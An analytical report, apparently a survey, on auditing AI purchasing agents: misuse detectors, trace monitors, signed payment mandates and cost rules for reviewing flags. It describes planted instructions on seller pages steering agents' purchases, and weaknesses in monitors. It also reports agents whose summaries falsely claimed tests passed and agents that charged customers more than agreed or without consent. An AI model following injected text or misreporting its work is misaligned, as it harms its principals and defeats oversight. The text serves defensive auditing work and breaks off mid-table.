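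All these results rest on very little distinct text. The benchmark's 758 pieces of reasoning contain only 51 different strings. Each appears about 15 times on average, so a judge that happens to recognise one more string could gain several points of recall.

### Comparing a stated intention with a payment

The language-model judge flagged 5% of the cases in which an agent's action differed from its stated intention, which is below its false-positive rate. It could not do better because it received only the reasoning, and the contradiction is visible only when the reasoning is compared with the payment request. The payment detector, which received only the request, flagged 13%.

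Srivastava and Paul's full system, which uses both records, flagged 59% of these sessions. They report that the reasoning layer alone flagged 52%, far more than any judge in the table, perhaps because each session contains several texts, any of which can raise a flag. If the reasoning and payment layers worked independently, together they would flag 58%. The 59% therefore looks like the result of running two detectors side by side, and it doesn't show how much comparing the records directly would add.

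A direct comparison would extract the payee and amount from the reasoning and check them against the payment request, but extracting them reliably is difficult. A program that takes the last price in "I'll pay $200 here, because the other supplier charges $260" would read $260. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that the measured rate of mismatch between agents' stated and actual decisions varied about tenfold, depending on whether a program searched free text for the last matching phrase or read an explicit decision tag. The laboratory could avoid this problem by making its agent write the intended payee and amount in fixed fields before every payment.

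Even a real mismatch may be harmless, since agents often change their plans. In *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026) studied 5,851 sessions in which real developers used coding agents. In the 2,646 sessions with a recoverable plan, agents abandoned 28% of the steps they had announced. How far an agent departed from its plan did not predict whether the developer later changed the agent's code. The study compared broad types of action, such as reading a file or running a command, so it provides little evidence about changed payees or amounts. Still, it suggests that an auditor should flag differences in those two fields and ignore most other changes of plan.

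### Velocity counted in turns

Traces also allow detectors that use the sequence of actions and make little use of the agent's explanations. *A Low-Latency Fraud Detection Layer for Detecting Adversarial Interaction Patterns* (Yu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) adapts features from payment fraud detection for this purpose. Card systems often count transactions per minute or hour, whereas Yu and colleagues count turns, each made up of one input to the agent and the action it takes in response. Counting turns suits software well because a faster server increases an agent's purchases per minute but not the number of turns it needs.

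The velocity feature is the share of the last three turns in which the agent used a high-risk tool. Novelty features mark email recipients and files that do not appear in a profile of harmless runs. Escalation features track whether the agent moves towards riskier tools. Another counts the turns between the agent first reading a sensitive file and sending something outside.

Yu and colleagues generated 12,000 synthetic interactions from templates and kept 2,400 for testing, half of them attacks. In three of the four types of attack, the attacker tries to steal data, for example by having the agent read a confidential file and email it to an outsider. In the fourth, the agent moves step by step from low-risk to high-risk tools. None of the four involves a purchase. An XGBoost classifier used 42 features to score each run turn by turn, before the agent carried out its next action. The researchers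 compared it with keyword rules and with text classifiers built on a small language model.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | Attacks stopped | Time per check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 100% | 25% | 68% | 0.4 ms |
| Text of the current turn | 100% | 15% | 15% | 43 ms |
| Text of the last three turns | 99% | 55% | 77% | 43 ms |
| XGBoost with 42 features | 90% | 66% | 92% | 4.6 ms |

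XGBoost stopped 92% of attacks even though its recall was only 66%, because one alarm before the final step is enough to stop an attack. Recall is calculated over every partial run that later ends in an attack, including first turns that look harmless.

The 90% precision was measured on a test set in which half of the runs were attacks. Precision would fall to roughly 8% if only 1% of runs contained misuse. Bai and Qiu's balanced procurement data has the same limitation.

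In the ablation, the 11 features modelled on payment fraud achieved an F1 score of 0.76 alone, compared with 0.81 for all 42 features. Removing those 11 cut the share of attacks stopped from 94% to 76%, a larger drop than removing any other group caused. F1 fell to 0.68 without them, but to 0.65 without the features that summarise the session, such as retries and repeated actions. This contradicts Yu and colleagues' claim that removing the payment-fraud features lowered F1 the most. The full model's F1 is 0.81 in the ablation but 0.76 in the main comparison, so differences of a few points mean little.

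The fraud features had an advantage because the researchers designed several of them for the attack patterns in their templates. For example, the feature that counts turns between reading a file and sending data fits an attack that does those two things in that order. The laboratory's equivalent might be the number of turns between reading an unfamiliar web page and first paying a new account. That gap would be short in the redirected glove purchase, but an honest purchase from a new supplier would look similar.

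### Audits before, during and after a run

An auditor can check an agent before, during or after a run. *CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares audit methods at all three stages. Before the run, the auditor has only the agent's configuration and checks it for capabilities the agent doesn't need, such as the power to add payees. During the run, the auditor tries to predict failure from the unfinished trace. Afterwards, the complete trace may show whether the run failed and which step caused the failure.

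One of their tests uses 660 runs from tau-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for an airline and a shop. They measured detection with ROC-AUC, the probability that a method scores a randomly chosen failed run higher than a randomly chosen successful one, so guessing gives 0.5. With complete traces, the methods scored between 0.49 and 0.67. None reached 0.70 at any earlier point in a run either, so a monitor built on them would give poor warning while an agent was still working.

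These methods mostly use the length and structure of a run, such as which steps depend on earlier ones, rather than the meaning of its text. They did better on 376 coding runs, with a top score of 0.85, but failed runs tended to be shorter, so length alone was a clue to failure. Adding information about dependencies raised the score by 0.147 over a simple model of run length, but lowered it by 0.005 compared with a more flexible one. Anyone who tests a trace detector on purchases should likewise check how well the number of steps alone predicts misuse.

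Language models were somewhat useful for finding the step that went wrong. GPT-5.5 did best of the eleven in the main comparison, naming the decisive step in 45% of 126 failed runs. In separate tests, the newer GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 scored between 45% and 50%. An auditor could use one of these models to decide where to start reading, but would have to keep reading in about half of cases because the model had not named the right step.

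Zhao and colleagues also found a shortcut in their labels. Their configurations come from six sources, and in one of them the capability the task needs always comes first in the list. A rule that flagged everything after the first item found all 510 unneeded capabilities without a false alarm, and without reading their names. A purchasing benchmark could have the same flaw. If its simulator always put the planted instruction on the last page before payment, a detector could achieve a perfect score by learning that position.

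CatchBench's detection labels record whether the agent failed its task, which is different from misuse. An agent that can't find the enzyme anywhere fails without misusing its purchasing authority. The storage box purchase would count as a success, because the technician received what he asked for. The scores therefore suggest how much the structure of a trace reveals about a run, but they don't estimate recall for misuse.

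### Successful runs that broke the rules

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, looked for rule-breaking in tau-bench runs that had earned full marks. They ran three models on the airline and shop tasks and checked each successful run against six requirements. The agent had to follow the company's policy, describe it correctly, do what it claimed to have done, report data accurately, respect the customer's wishes and answer the customer's questions.

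The share of successes that broke at least one requirement ranged from about 27% for GPT-5 to 76% for the shop and 78% for the airline with Mistral-Large-3. In one case, a customer agreed to pay $69 and the agent charged $209. In another, a payment by certificate failed and the agent switched to the customer's gift card without asking again. Both would look like ordinary charges in a payment record, because only the conversation shows the agreed price and the lack of consent.

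The percentages do not measure misuse of spending authority, because many violations were false statements that cost nobody money directly, such as telling a customer the wrong baggage allowance. In the airline runs that each model completed improperly, breaches of policy by action or decision made up 35% of GPT-5's errors and 24% of Mistral-Large-3's.

GPT-5 also judged the runs, including its own, and came out best. Cao, Driouich and Thomas checked all 131 airline successes it had marked as improper and agreed with 94% to 95% of the verdicts for each model. That supports the flags but can't show how many violations the judge missed. The judge also received the policy, which an auditor would have only if the laboratory had written its procedures down, and information about the correct solution, which an auditor would rarely have.

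### How far stated reasoning can be trusted

The reasoning in a trace is text the model generated, and it may leave out what influenced a decision. *Mind the GAP* cites an experiment in which models that used a hint mentioned it in fewer than 20% of cases. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) describes similar results, in which biased prompts led models to write plausible reasoning that did not reflect how they reached their answers. It concludes that an audit based on such text is unsound if the text does not match the computation.

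An auditor can check an agent's stated plans more easily than its stated reasons. If an agent writes that it will split an order and then does so, the payment records confirm the statement. But if it writes that it chose a supplier on price, a planted instruction on the supplier's page may still have influenced the choice. The auditor should therefore treat a stated plan as a lead to check against the agent's actions, and give little weight to an innocent explanation that no other record supports.

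An agent's stated decision seems to be a more reliable guide to its action than the reasoning before it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* reports that its agents generally carried out their stated decisions but often drew the wrong conclusions from their own reasoning. For example, an agent might list three prices correctly, call the second-lowest the cheapest, and then buy at that price as it said it would.

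The agent's closing summary is a particularly poor substitute for the full trace. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich found that summaries in their coding sessions mentioned about one action in eleven on average. When an agent had departed from its plan, its summary tended to resemble the abandoned plan more than the work the agent had done. In one summary, the agent claimed that all tests had passed, although it had run none. A purchasing agent could also report that it compared three suppliers when it had opened only one supplier's page, and the list of tool calls would show the error.

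Using another language model for this check introduces its own bias. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich compared a model's verdicts with a human reader's on 99 claims from the summaries. The model accepted 67% as supported by the log, while the human accepted 36%. An auditor who relies on a model should first test it on claims checked by hand.

Many traces contain no reasoning. Only 11.5% of the coding sessions had separate reasoning text, and its median length was 40 characters, which suggests short summaries of the original. *AgentSpy* (2026) notes that some providers encrypt the reasoning they return, so the user's trace shows only the agent's actions. Its own monitoring rules don't need the reasoning because they use system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system. A laboratory that depends on a judge of the agent's reasoning could lose that judge when it changes provider,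 but a check for a missing approval would still work.

### The privacy cost of keeping traces

The material that makes a trace useful is often private. A researcher's request for reagents may describe an unpublished experiment, and a consumer's shopping request may reveal an illness. *Agents That Know Too Much* (2026), a survey of privacy in AI agents, concludes that sensitive data can leak at any step of a run, not only in the final answer. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), which presents a collection of traces for research, warns that traces may also expose a company's proprietary logic. No real users were recorded for the collection, possible personal identifiers were filtered out, and each trace was inspected by hand before release.

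Redacting identifiers from a trace can remove the evidence of an agent's error and still leave customers identifiable. *Where the Evidence Lives* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 ways of preparing traces for an outside engineer, using synthetic workflows in which an agent sometimes handled the wrong customer's records. One method replaced email addresses and similar identifiers with placeholders. A diagnostic program found all 60 cases involving the wrong customer or a mixture of customers in the original traces, but none in the redacted ones. A search of the redacted traces still singled out the requested customer in 225 of 240 runs, because other identifying details had survived, such as an encoded email address in a notification.

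Two other methods worked better. In the first, the company that holds the trace makes the comparison itself and passes on only the result. For the redirected glove payment, this could be "the payee's account does not match the supplier's account on file". In the second, the company replaces each identifier with a pseudonym that stays the same throughout one run, so the recipient can make the comparison. With either method, the diagnostic program repaired as many faults as it did with the full trace, and the search identified no customer.

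A separately written program produced correct results in all 42 faulty cases with pseudonyms, but in only 39 of them with ready-made comparisons. The holder of the trace has to decide in advance which comparisons to provide, so an auditor who later thinks of a different question may not be able to answer it.

Numbers can also identify people. Someone who already knew how many records each customer had could pick out the right customer in 97 of the 240 runs, whichever of the 15 methods Xu and colleagues used. Removing certain counts from the version with ready-made comparisons prevented this. Order totals might identify a buyer in the same way, but an auditor needs them to check a spending limit.

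Deleting private text may be impossible once it has left the company. The first public versions of CatchBench included the original task and role descriptions from all 1,187 configurations, and some of the people who wrote these descriptions had put their contact details in them. Zhao and colleagues removed the descriptions from the current version, but anyone can still read them in the history of the public repository.

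## Can a log separate misuse from a purchase the user wanted?

Suppose the laboratory's auditor finds a strange, two-week-old entry in the agent's payment log. On a Friday at 19:42, the agent paid $470 to a supplier it had never used for 60 kg of dry ice, with delivery the same evening. Dry ice is a consumable, and the price is under the $500 limit. But the laboratory also requires the manager's approval for a first order from any new supplier, and the payment log has no field for approvals.

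Using the figures assumed earlier, the probability that this purchase was misuse is about 7%, given the new supplier, the amount just under the limit and the rare category of goods. The ice has evaporated, so nobody can check the storeroom for it.

### Four stories behind one entry

The entry may record an urgent order. Perhaps a freezer failed at seven, and the technician called the manager, who told him to buy dry ice from anyone who could deliver that night. The technician then typed, "Order 60 kg of dry ice for tonight. The manager has approved a new supplier."

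The log may also record a purchase the agent made because it misread a request. A researcher planning a shipment asked the agent who could supply 60 kg of dry ice that evening and at what price. The agent found a supplier and placed the order.

The agent may instead have followed a planted instruction. Perhaps a researcher asked it to restock sample tubes, and a seller's page told purchasing software to order 60 kg of dry ice from a certain company with every case of tubes.

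Finally, the purchase may have been private. No freezer failed, and the technician wanted the ice for a party. He typed the same message as in the urgent order, then met the courier at the door.

Only the urgent order is proper, but all four stories produce the same payment entry, so the entry's likelihood ratio is about 1 for any two of them. More indicators from the same log won't help if all four stories produce them too. To choose between two stories, the auditor needs another record that is more likely under one than the other.

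| Pair of stories | Record that could separate them | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent order or misreading | The original request | "Can you get us dry ice tonight?" fits both |
| Urgent order or planted instruction | The source of each text the agent read | The provider may have deleted the page's text |
| Misreading or planted instruction | The original request and a copy of the page | A false statement of fact may not look like an instruction |
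| Misreading or private purchase | The original request and the person who made it | A shared account hides that person |
| Planted instruction or private purchase | The source of each text | The technician may have written the page himself |
| Urgent order or private purchase | None in the purchasing systems | The request, requester and supplier are identical |

The freezer's temperature log could help with the last pair, because a failure would show that the laboratory needed the ice, but it would not show that the manager approved the order. Suppose the freezer failed, but a colleague moved the samples to a spare one. The manager then told the technician not to order ice, and the technician ordered it anyway. The temperature log, the telephone company's record of a call and the agent's trace would all look the same as for a proper urgent order.

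System records may also fail to distinguish a dishonest seller from a careless one. Louck and colleagues found in their tests that a false claim about stock could steer an agent to a more expensive product while the agent's signed basket still matched the listing. An auditor who has the page can see that the claim influenced the choice, but can't tell whether the seller lied or forgot to update the stock list.

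### What the log lacks

The payment log shows what the agent bought and for how much, but not the purpose. An order for 60 kg of ice could be for preserving samples or cooling drinks. The delegation labels that Mishra and Sharad propose would not let an auditor distinguish between intent, error and manipulation either.

The log also omits approvals given by telephone or in a corridor. An auditor could treat a missing written approval as an indicator of misuse, but its strength depends on how often honest staff order without one. Suppose private purchases never have a written approval and nine out of ten genuine urgent orders don't either. The likelihood ratio for a missing approval is then 1 / 0.9, or about 1.1, so its absence is almost no evidence of misuse. If only one in ten genuine urgent orders lacked a written approval, the ratio would be 10.

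People also change their minds without telling the agent. In his interview with Help Net Security, Kossmann warns that a permission may stay valid long after the user's intent has changed. Suppose a researcher asks the agent at 15:00 for dry ice that evening, and at 17:00 the courier cancels the shipment. The researcher tells a colleague but forgets to tell the agent, which places the order at 19:42. Nobody wanted the ice by then, but the agent had no way to know, so the order is hard to call misuse. The log would be the same if the researcher had wanted the ice all along and made up the cancellation after seeing the bill.

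An outside auditor may also lack knowledge that everyone in the laboratory takes for granted. For example, the auditor may not know that the department downstairs gives away dry ice, which would make a $470 order look wasteful, or that the failed freezer holds ten years of samples, which would easily justify it.

### Interviews and the fraud triangle

When investigators look into a human buyer's conduct, they can fill many of these gaps by talking to people. They usually collect documents and speak to witnesses before interviewing the suspect, so they can compare his answers with what they already know. In the dry ice case, they could ask the manager and the technician separately what each said on the phone. If the manager remembers refusing, the investigators have evidence that no computer recorded, although one of the two may be lying or mistaken.

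Investigators often organise such an inquiry around the fraud triangle, a model that grew out of the criminologist Donald Cressey's 1953 study of convicted embezzlers. Its three conditions for fraud are pressure, such as a debt; opportunity, such as access to money with little supervision; and rationalisation, the story the person tells himself to make the act acceptable. Many honest people also have debts and access to money, so the triangle is better for deciding what to ask than for proving guilt.

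Opportunity applies to an agent almost unchanged. The auditor can list the accounts the agent could pay, its limits and the checks it could avoid, usually more completely than for a person. Pressure applies only loosely. An agent has no debts, but a request such as "get it tonight, whatever it takes" may lead it to skip an approval, and the auditor can find that wording in the trace.

Rationalisation is the weakest part of the comparison. An agent may write that a new supplier is acceptable because the request is urgent, which resembles an excuse. But the stated reason may not be what led to the order, and the agent has no reputation or conscience to protect.

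All three conditions still apply to the technician. The agent may even give him more opportunity, because the payment log names the agent as the buyer. An auditor who finds no motive in the software should therefore look next at the people who could have instructed it, and interviewing them is as useful as before.

### Can an auditor question the agent?

If the auditor asks a language model why it bought the ice, it will produce an answer. Unless the agent kept a memory of the run, it has to construct that answer from the trace the auditor gives it, much as an outside reader would. If the trace still includes the planted sentence, that sentence may influence the explanation too.

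*RAILS* (2026), a proposed system for settling agents' obligations, treats an agent's report about itself as a weak class of evidence. The parties agree in advance on the weakest class that can support a payment. If a language-model judge relies on the agent's report, its verdict is downgraded to the same class as the report, so that even a confident verdict can't make the report look like independent evidence.

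Questioning the agent can still be useful if its answers point to something the auditor can check. Asking which text named a supplier is more useful than asking whether the agent meant to help the laboratory, because only the first answer could lead to a line in the trace. The auditor can also test the agent with a false premise, for example by asking why it turned down a discount that nobody had offered. If the agent gives a reason, its other explanations deserve little weight.

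Running the agent again is a better test because it produces behaviour as well as words. Because an agent's steps can vary from run to run, the auditor needs many repetitions. The following procedure would test for a planted instruction:

1. Restore the original request, the saved web pages and the same version of the model and its instructions.
2. Replace the payment service with a dummy that accepts orders without moving money.
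3. Run the agent 20 times with the suspicious sentence on the page and 20 times without it.
4. Compare how often it orders the ice.

If the agent orders ice in 14 of the 20 runs with the planted instruction and in none of the runs without it, the instruction very probably can cause the purchase. If the agent never orders ice in either set, the auditor still can't rule out the instruction as the cause. With zero orders in 20 runs, the true rate of ordering ice could be as high as 14% at 95% confidence, and the original purchase could have been one of those rare cases.

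The dummy payment service is essential. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) cites research showing that a restored agent may write a slightly different request from the original. A real payment service might treat that request as new and pay for a second delivery.

Neither method can separate the urgent order from the private purchase. Let *X* be everything the agent received: the technician's message, the web pages and its instructions. In both stories *X* is the same, and whatever the agent later says or does depends only on *X* and chance. Therefore

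*P*(answer | urgent order) = *P*(answer | private purchase)

and the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Asking a better question or using a more capable model doesn't change this, because the agent never heard the telephone call.

### Denials that nobody can test

Repudiation is the denial of something a person really did or authorised. Suppose the manager did approve the technician's order by telephone. When the finance department complains about the price, the manager says the call was about something else, and no record contradicts this. If the technician had made up the approval, the manager's denial would be true, but no record would prove it.

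The benchmark by Srivastava and Paul has no class for a dishonest principal, so a detector's score on it does not measure how well the detector identifies false denials. In *Beyond the Mandate*, Aviv, Gandhi and colleagues (2026) include a user who denies having consented among the threats to AP2. They link this threat to weak retention of evidence and to mandates that nobody can trace to an authorised signer.

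Sellers don't know what they would have to prove. Michael Greenwood, an analyst at Juniper Research, asks whether a merchant must show that it fulfilled the order as advertised or that the customer consented to the agent's purchase. The dry ice supplier could probably prove delivery with the courier's receipt. But it can't access the laboratory's telephone calls, and it has lost the typing and device signals that sellers use to recognise customers.

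Companies that run agents can also deny what their agents did. *SPICE-INTENT-CHAIN* (2026), a draft internet standard, describes an agent that produces a harmful instruction, which a second agent follows. The first agent's operator claims that a later filter must have inserted the text. To settle such disputes, the draft proposes that every agent sign hashes of what it received and what it produced. In the ice example, these signatures could show whether the order to buy came from the laboratory's agent or was inserted later, but not whether the technician's message was true.

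### Do signed mandates settle the matter?

Mastercard and Google introduced Verifiable Intent in March 2026 to answer such denials. Fourez (2026), Mastercard's chief digital officer, presents the company's case in *When AI starts buying for you, trust becomes the product*. A tamper-resistant record would link the customer's identity, the instructions and the purchase, so that customers, merchants and card issuers could rely on the same facts in a dispute. Each party would see only the details it needs. Mastercard plans to build the system into its Agent Pay service.

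Mastercard's *Verifiable Intent* (2026), the draft specification, describes three layers of signed records for purchases that an agent makes alone:

1. The company that provides the payment credential signs a record linking the manager's identity and card to a key on the manager's device. It lasts about a year.
2. The manager's device signs the limits on the purchase and names the agent's key. This permission lasts between 24 hours and 30 days.
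3. The agent signs the final payment for the card network and the final checkout for the seller. Matching codes link the two records, which last about five minutes.

The FIDO Alliance says the customer must also complete a biometric step, such as a fingerprint check, before the agent can buy. A manager who had signed a permission for up to $500 would then find it hard to deny granting it. The 30-day maximum also helps when someone changes their mind, since the laboratory's permission until the end of the year would need a new signature at least every 30 days.

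Critics accept most of this but object to the larger claim. Bhatia and Neuman call the cryptography sound but the name misleading, because it combines whether a payment was under the limit with whether the person wanted the purchase. Software can check the limit before and after a payment, but nobody can confirm afterwards what the person wanted, because later feedback depends on how things turned out. The manager may remember the ice as an unnecessary purchase if the freezer starts working again at half past eight, while the same order looks like good judgement if it stays broken.

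Mastercard's own documents support part of this criticism. The specification lists buying the wrong product among the risks that motivated it, but software enforces only limits such as the amount, payee and merchant. The product's name, brand, colour and size are included only as context. The specification also leaves dispute resolution out of scope, although Fourez promises an audit trail that resolves disputes quickly and fairly.

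Two criticisms of AP2 appeared in August 2026. Luitel credits the protocol with preserving the user's approved limits and the information each participant saw, but objects that it does not determine who bears the loss. Aviv and colleagues analysed version 0.2 and concluded that valid signatures do not ensure that a purchase reflects what the user wanted if someone has manipulated the information the agent used. They found no complete public deployment to examine, so they built their own. *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) makes the narrower claim that mandates are strong evidence for the facts signed in them, which do not include whether the basket matches the person's request.

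If the manager signed a mandate allowing purchases of up to $500 from any supplier, all four dry ice orders pass. If the mandate lists only the usual suppliers, all four fail, including the urgent order that would have saved the samples. The result is the same for all four stories under either mandate because they differ in facts the mandate doesn't contain.

Verifiable Intent also has a mode in which the customer confirms the exact basket and the agent only forwards it. The manager would then see "60 kg of dry ice, $470" and would probably refuse it in every story except the urgent order. The manager's decision is good evidence of what they wanted, but this mode requires them to approve each purchase, which is the work the laboratory gave to the agent.

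An auditor can sometimes reach a firm conclusion about misuse, so Bhatia and Neuman go too far if they mean that one never can. Auditors already decide such cases about human buyers, whose intent nobody can observe either. Misuse depends on the terms and evident purpose of the delegation, so the auditor needs to know what people said and what the agent could have known, and somebody could have recorded both. Mandates settle many disputes about limits and signatures. In other disputes, what a mandate contains matters more than how widely mandates are adopted, although Greenwood adds that Verifiable Intent doesn't help a seller when a purchase doesn't involve Mastercard or Google.

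### Four ways to add the missing evidence

The laboratory could keep more evidence about why it buys things. Each way of doing this would take extra work or money and would give a dishonest person another record to falsify.

| Remedy | Effort | Privacy cost | New way to deceive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Store the original instruction | Low: save the text and link it to the order | Requests often contain private details | Write a false reason into the request |
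| Require a purpose code | A few seconds for each request | Codes may reveal projects or staff problems | Choose a plausible code |
| Ask the principal after a flag | An interruption for every flag | Reviewers learn the reasons for personal or confidential purchases | Send a fake confirmation, or deny a purchase that turned out badly |
| Link orders to calendars or tickets | High: connect the systems and keep their entries accurate | Calendars contain private appointments | Create the ticket or appointment first |

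Storing the original instruction is the most worthwhile of the four because it exposes most misreadings. Luitel proposes that the agent's provider keep the user's words and turn them into limits, which the user approves before the agent starts. An investigator could then compare the words with the limits. In the misreading, the investigator would see that the researcher had only asked about price but the rule allowed a purchase. The stored instruction would not reveal that the technician lied about the manager approving the order.

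The laboratory could give the supplier a hash of the instruction instead of sending the text with the payment. It would calculate the hash from the text and some secret random characters, so that nobody could guess a short request from the hash. In a dispute, the laboratory would reveal the text and the random characters, and the supplier could confirm that the text had not changed.

Some systems might instead send a score, such as a 92% match with the user's intent. Bhatia and Neuman argue that trusting a bare score is worse than receiving nothing, because the other company can't check the score without seeing the private conversation it is based on.

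A purpose code is useful when it makes a specific claim that an auditor can check against another record. "Urgent" is nearly useless for this, but an auditor can check "failure of freezer 3" against that freezer's temperature log. The person who makes the request should choose the code. If the agent fills it in, the code only records the agent's interpretation of the request, which an attacker may have shaped with a planted instruction.

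Of the remedies in the table, only confirmation by the principal can add a telephone call to the record. The question should go directly to the manager, through a channel the technician and the agent can't write to. It should also be open, such as "What did you agree to buy on Friday?", because a manager asked "Did you approve this $470 order?" may quickly say yes without trying to remember. Asking the same evening leaves less time for the outcome to influence the answer.

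If most flags are false alarms, as in the earlier example, a manager who is asked about every one will soon press "yes" automatically, and the answers will be worthless. Bhatia and Neuman call this warning fatigue and suggest requiring more certainty for actions that nobody can reverse. Buying dry ice is one such action, since the supplier can't take it back on Monday.

Waiting for an answer can cause a loss. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an agent pays a deposit on a flat, and a security monitor then stops the application because the letting agency's software demands too much personal data. The user loses the deposit without having had a chance to decide. The laboratory could lose its samples if the manager is asleep at 19:42 and the system holds the ice order until morning. To avoid this, the laboratory could name a deputy who can answer in the evening, or let urgent orders through and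 ask afterwards.

Links to other systems are most convincing when nobody involved in the purchase can write the linked record. An alarm that the freezer sends automatically is better evidence than a repair ticket the technician opened two minutes before the order. Calendar entries are even weaker evidence, because outsiders can often send invitations and an agent that reads the calendar may follow an instruction hidden in one. The laboratory could link the ice order only to the freezer's alarm and leave the staff's calendars out of the log.

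## When is a flag worth acting on?

An auditor who can't tell whether a purchase was misuse can still decide whether it is worth reviewing. The decision depends on the probability of misuse *p*, the loss *L* that a review could prevent, and the cost *c* of the review.

| Decision | Cost if the purchase is proper | Cost if it is misuse |
|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 0 | *L* |
| Review it | *c* | *c* |

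Letting the purchase pass costs *pL* on average. Reviewing it costs *c* whatever the reviewer finds. The auditor should therefore review when

*pL* > *c*, or equivalently *p* > *c* / *L*

*Instance-Dependent Cost-Sensitive Learning for Detecting Transfer Fraud* (Höppner, Baesens and colleagues, 2020) derives this rule for bank transfers, with *L* equal to the amount sent. In its example, a €1,000 transfer has a 10% probability of fraud, and handling a flag costs €10. Letting the transfer pass would cost €100 on average, so the bank should stop it even though it is probably legitimate.

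Suppose the laboratory's agent places a $490 order and a review costs $25, an assumed figure for about half an hour of someone's time. If a review would prevent the whole loss, it is worthwhile when the probability of misuse is above 5.1% ($25/$490). The four indicators combined earlier gave a probability of about 26%, or about 7% if two of them had the same cause. A review would save about $130 on average at the higher probability and $33 at the lower one, both more than it costs. The auditor should therefore review the order without first settling whether the indicators are independent.

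Höppner and colleagues warn that the rule requires true probabilities, not just a score that ranks purchases from most to least suspicious. If the laboratory's assumed likelihood ratios together exaggerate the odds by a factor of two, the 7% becomes 3.5%. The expected saving is then $17, which is less than the cost of the review.

### Which loss can a review prevent?

The preventable loss is often smaller than the payment. For the overpriced pipette tips, it is the $60 overcharge, so a $25 review is worth its cost only if the probability of an overcharge is above 42%. For the split enzyme order, the preventable loss may be close to zero because the laboratory needs the enzyme, but the manager may still want to know that the agent evaded a limit.

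The preventable loss can also be much larger than the payment. *A Survey of Online Card Payment Fraud Detection using Data Mining-based Methods* (2020) warns that counting only a transaction's own value can leave the early frauds on a stolen card unnoticed. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a $20 order is a thief testing the agent's credential. If only the $20 is counted, the order justifies spending $2 on a review. But if the thief could then spend the rest of the $5,000 monthly limit, a review that prevents this is worth about $500.

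A review can also delay a proper purchase. Butler, Fan and Faloutsos (2026), in *FraudFox*, describe a fraud system in use at Amazon that takes this into account. They object to multiplying price by probability and stopping there, because the result sends almost every expensive order to an investigator and holds up good customers. Their rule adds the seller's profit margin and a cost of friction *f* for each honest customer whom the seller investigates. Without the margin, which a buyer doesn't earn, it becomes:

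*p* > (*c* + *f*) / (*L* + *f*)

If delaying a proper $490 order costs the laboratory $40, the threshold rises from 5.1% to 12.3%. The auditor should still review the order at 26% but let it pass at 7%.

People who want to avoid a review can learn where the threshold lies. Butler and colleagues expect fraudulent orders to cluster just below it, so their system gives extra weight to confirmed cases near the threshold when it updates itself. Under the simple rule, a technician who kept every order from his company below $25 would never face a review, however suspicious the orders looked. Applying the rule to the total of all orders to each supplier would prevent this.

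### Payments of less than a cent

Reviewing a single payment of $0.007 can never be worth even one cent. Srivastava and Paul report that $0.007 was the median payment on the service behind their benchmark, where 99% of payments were no more than about $0.25. They assume that a review costs $1, which is 143 times the median payment.

In tests on synthetic traffic, operating the detector cost about seven times as much as the payments it protected. The paper's text gives a cost of $138, including $123 for reviews, to protect $18 of payments, while its table gives $130.27, or 7.2 times the payment volume. The table's totals rise by about $118 for each $1 added to the cost of a review, which matches the 118 false alarms expected among the 1,821 clean test sessions. The table may therefore leave out the cost of reviewing sessions with real attacks or accidental double payments. Including those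 reviews would raise the detector's cost further.

Cheaper reviews don't solve the problem. At ten cents each, the detector still costs 1.3 times the payment volume. Larger payments make more difference:

| Median payment | Operating cost as a multiple of payment volume |
|---|---|
| $0.007 | 7.2 |
| $0.05 | 1.2 |
| $0.50 | 0.30 |
| $5 | 0.22 |
| $500 | 0.21 |

Srivastava and Paul put the break-even point near a median payment of $0.05, though their figures suggest about $0.06. Above roughly $0.50, most of the cost comes from attacks the detector misses.

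This definition of breaking even is lenient because it compares the cost with all the money spent rather than the money saved. Suppose 1% of payments are misuse and, as in the benchmark, the detector catches 44% of them and flags 6.5% of proper payments. For every 100 payments, it flags about seven and catches, on average, less than half of one misused payment. If each review costs $1, checking every flag breaks even only if the average payment is at least about $16. At the laboratory's cost of $25 a review, the average payment must be at least about $390. A laboratory with an average order of $200 should therefore review only the flags that pass the test individually, based on each payment's probability of misuse and amount.

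For tiny payments, Srivastava and Paul conclude that a person can review only the agent as a whole, and only once enough evidence has accumulated against it. They don't specify how much is enough, but the same rule gives a threshold if *L* is the agent's future spending. An agent that makes 50,000 payments of $0.007 a month spends $350. If a review now would save the next month's spending, a $25 review is worthwhile once the probability that someone is misusing the agent exceeds about 7%. Until then, software can keep the running total and lower the agent's limit without human approval.

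### Six responses to a flag

A review is only one possible response, and some others take effect before anyone has looked at the purchase.

| Response | When it limits the loss | If the flag was a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Record the flag | Only if later evidence adds to it | Nothing to undo |
| Ask the principal | When the answer arrives | A short interruption |
| Lower the limit | From the next order | Someone restores the limit, but some orders are late |
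| Hold the payment | Immediately, for one order | Someone releases the payment, but the delivery slot may be gone |
| Suspend the agent | Immediately, for all its orders | Someone restarts the agent, but every unfinished task is late |
| Dispute the charge | Often weeks later, if at all | The laboratory withdraws the claim, but has annoyed a good supplier |

When evidence of misuse is weak, recording the flag and asking the manager are suitable responses because they are easy to undo. Lowering the spending limit is suitable when misuse is moderately likely and might affect later orders. A possible stolen credential calls for immediate suspension, even if theft is fairly unlikely, because a thief could spend the rest of the budget within minutes.

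Ogunsusi's simulated system can only approve a payment, reject it or send it to a person for review, and it sends most uncertain cases to review. It sent 98% of abnormal agent behaviour and 83% of impersonation to review, and rejected another 16% of impersonation. Ogunsusi cautions that the value of the payments the system stopped is not the same as prevented loss. A reviewer still has to decide each case correctly, and the simulation did not include reviewers.

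### When the money cannot come back

Whether to hold a payment or check it afterwards depends on how much of the money the laboratory could recover. Suppose holding a proper $490 order costs $60 in delay, and disputing a misused payment of the same size would recover 80% of it on average. Holding the misused payment would then save only the other 20%, or $98.

| Probability of misuse | Loss avoided by holding, payment 80% recoverable | Loss avoided by holding, payment irreversible | Expected cost of delay |
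|---|---|---|---|
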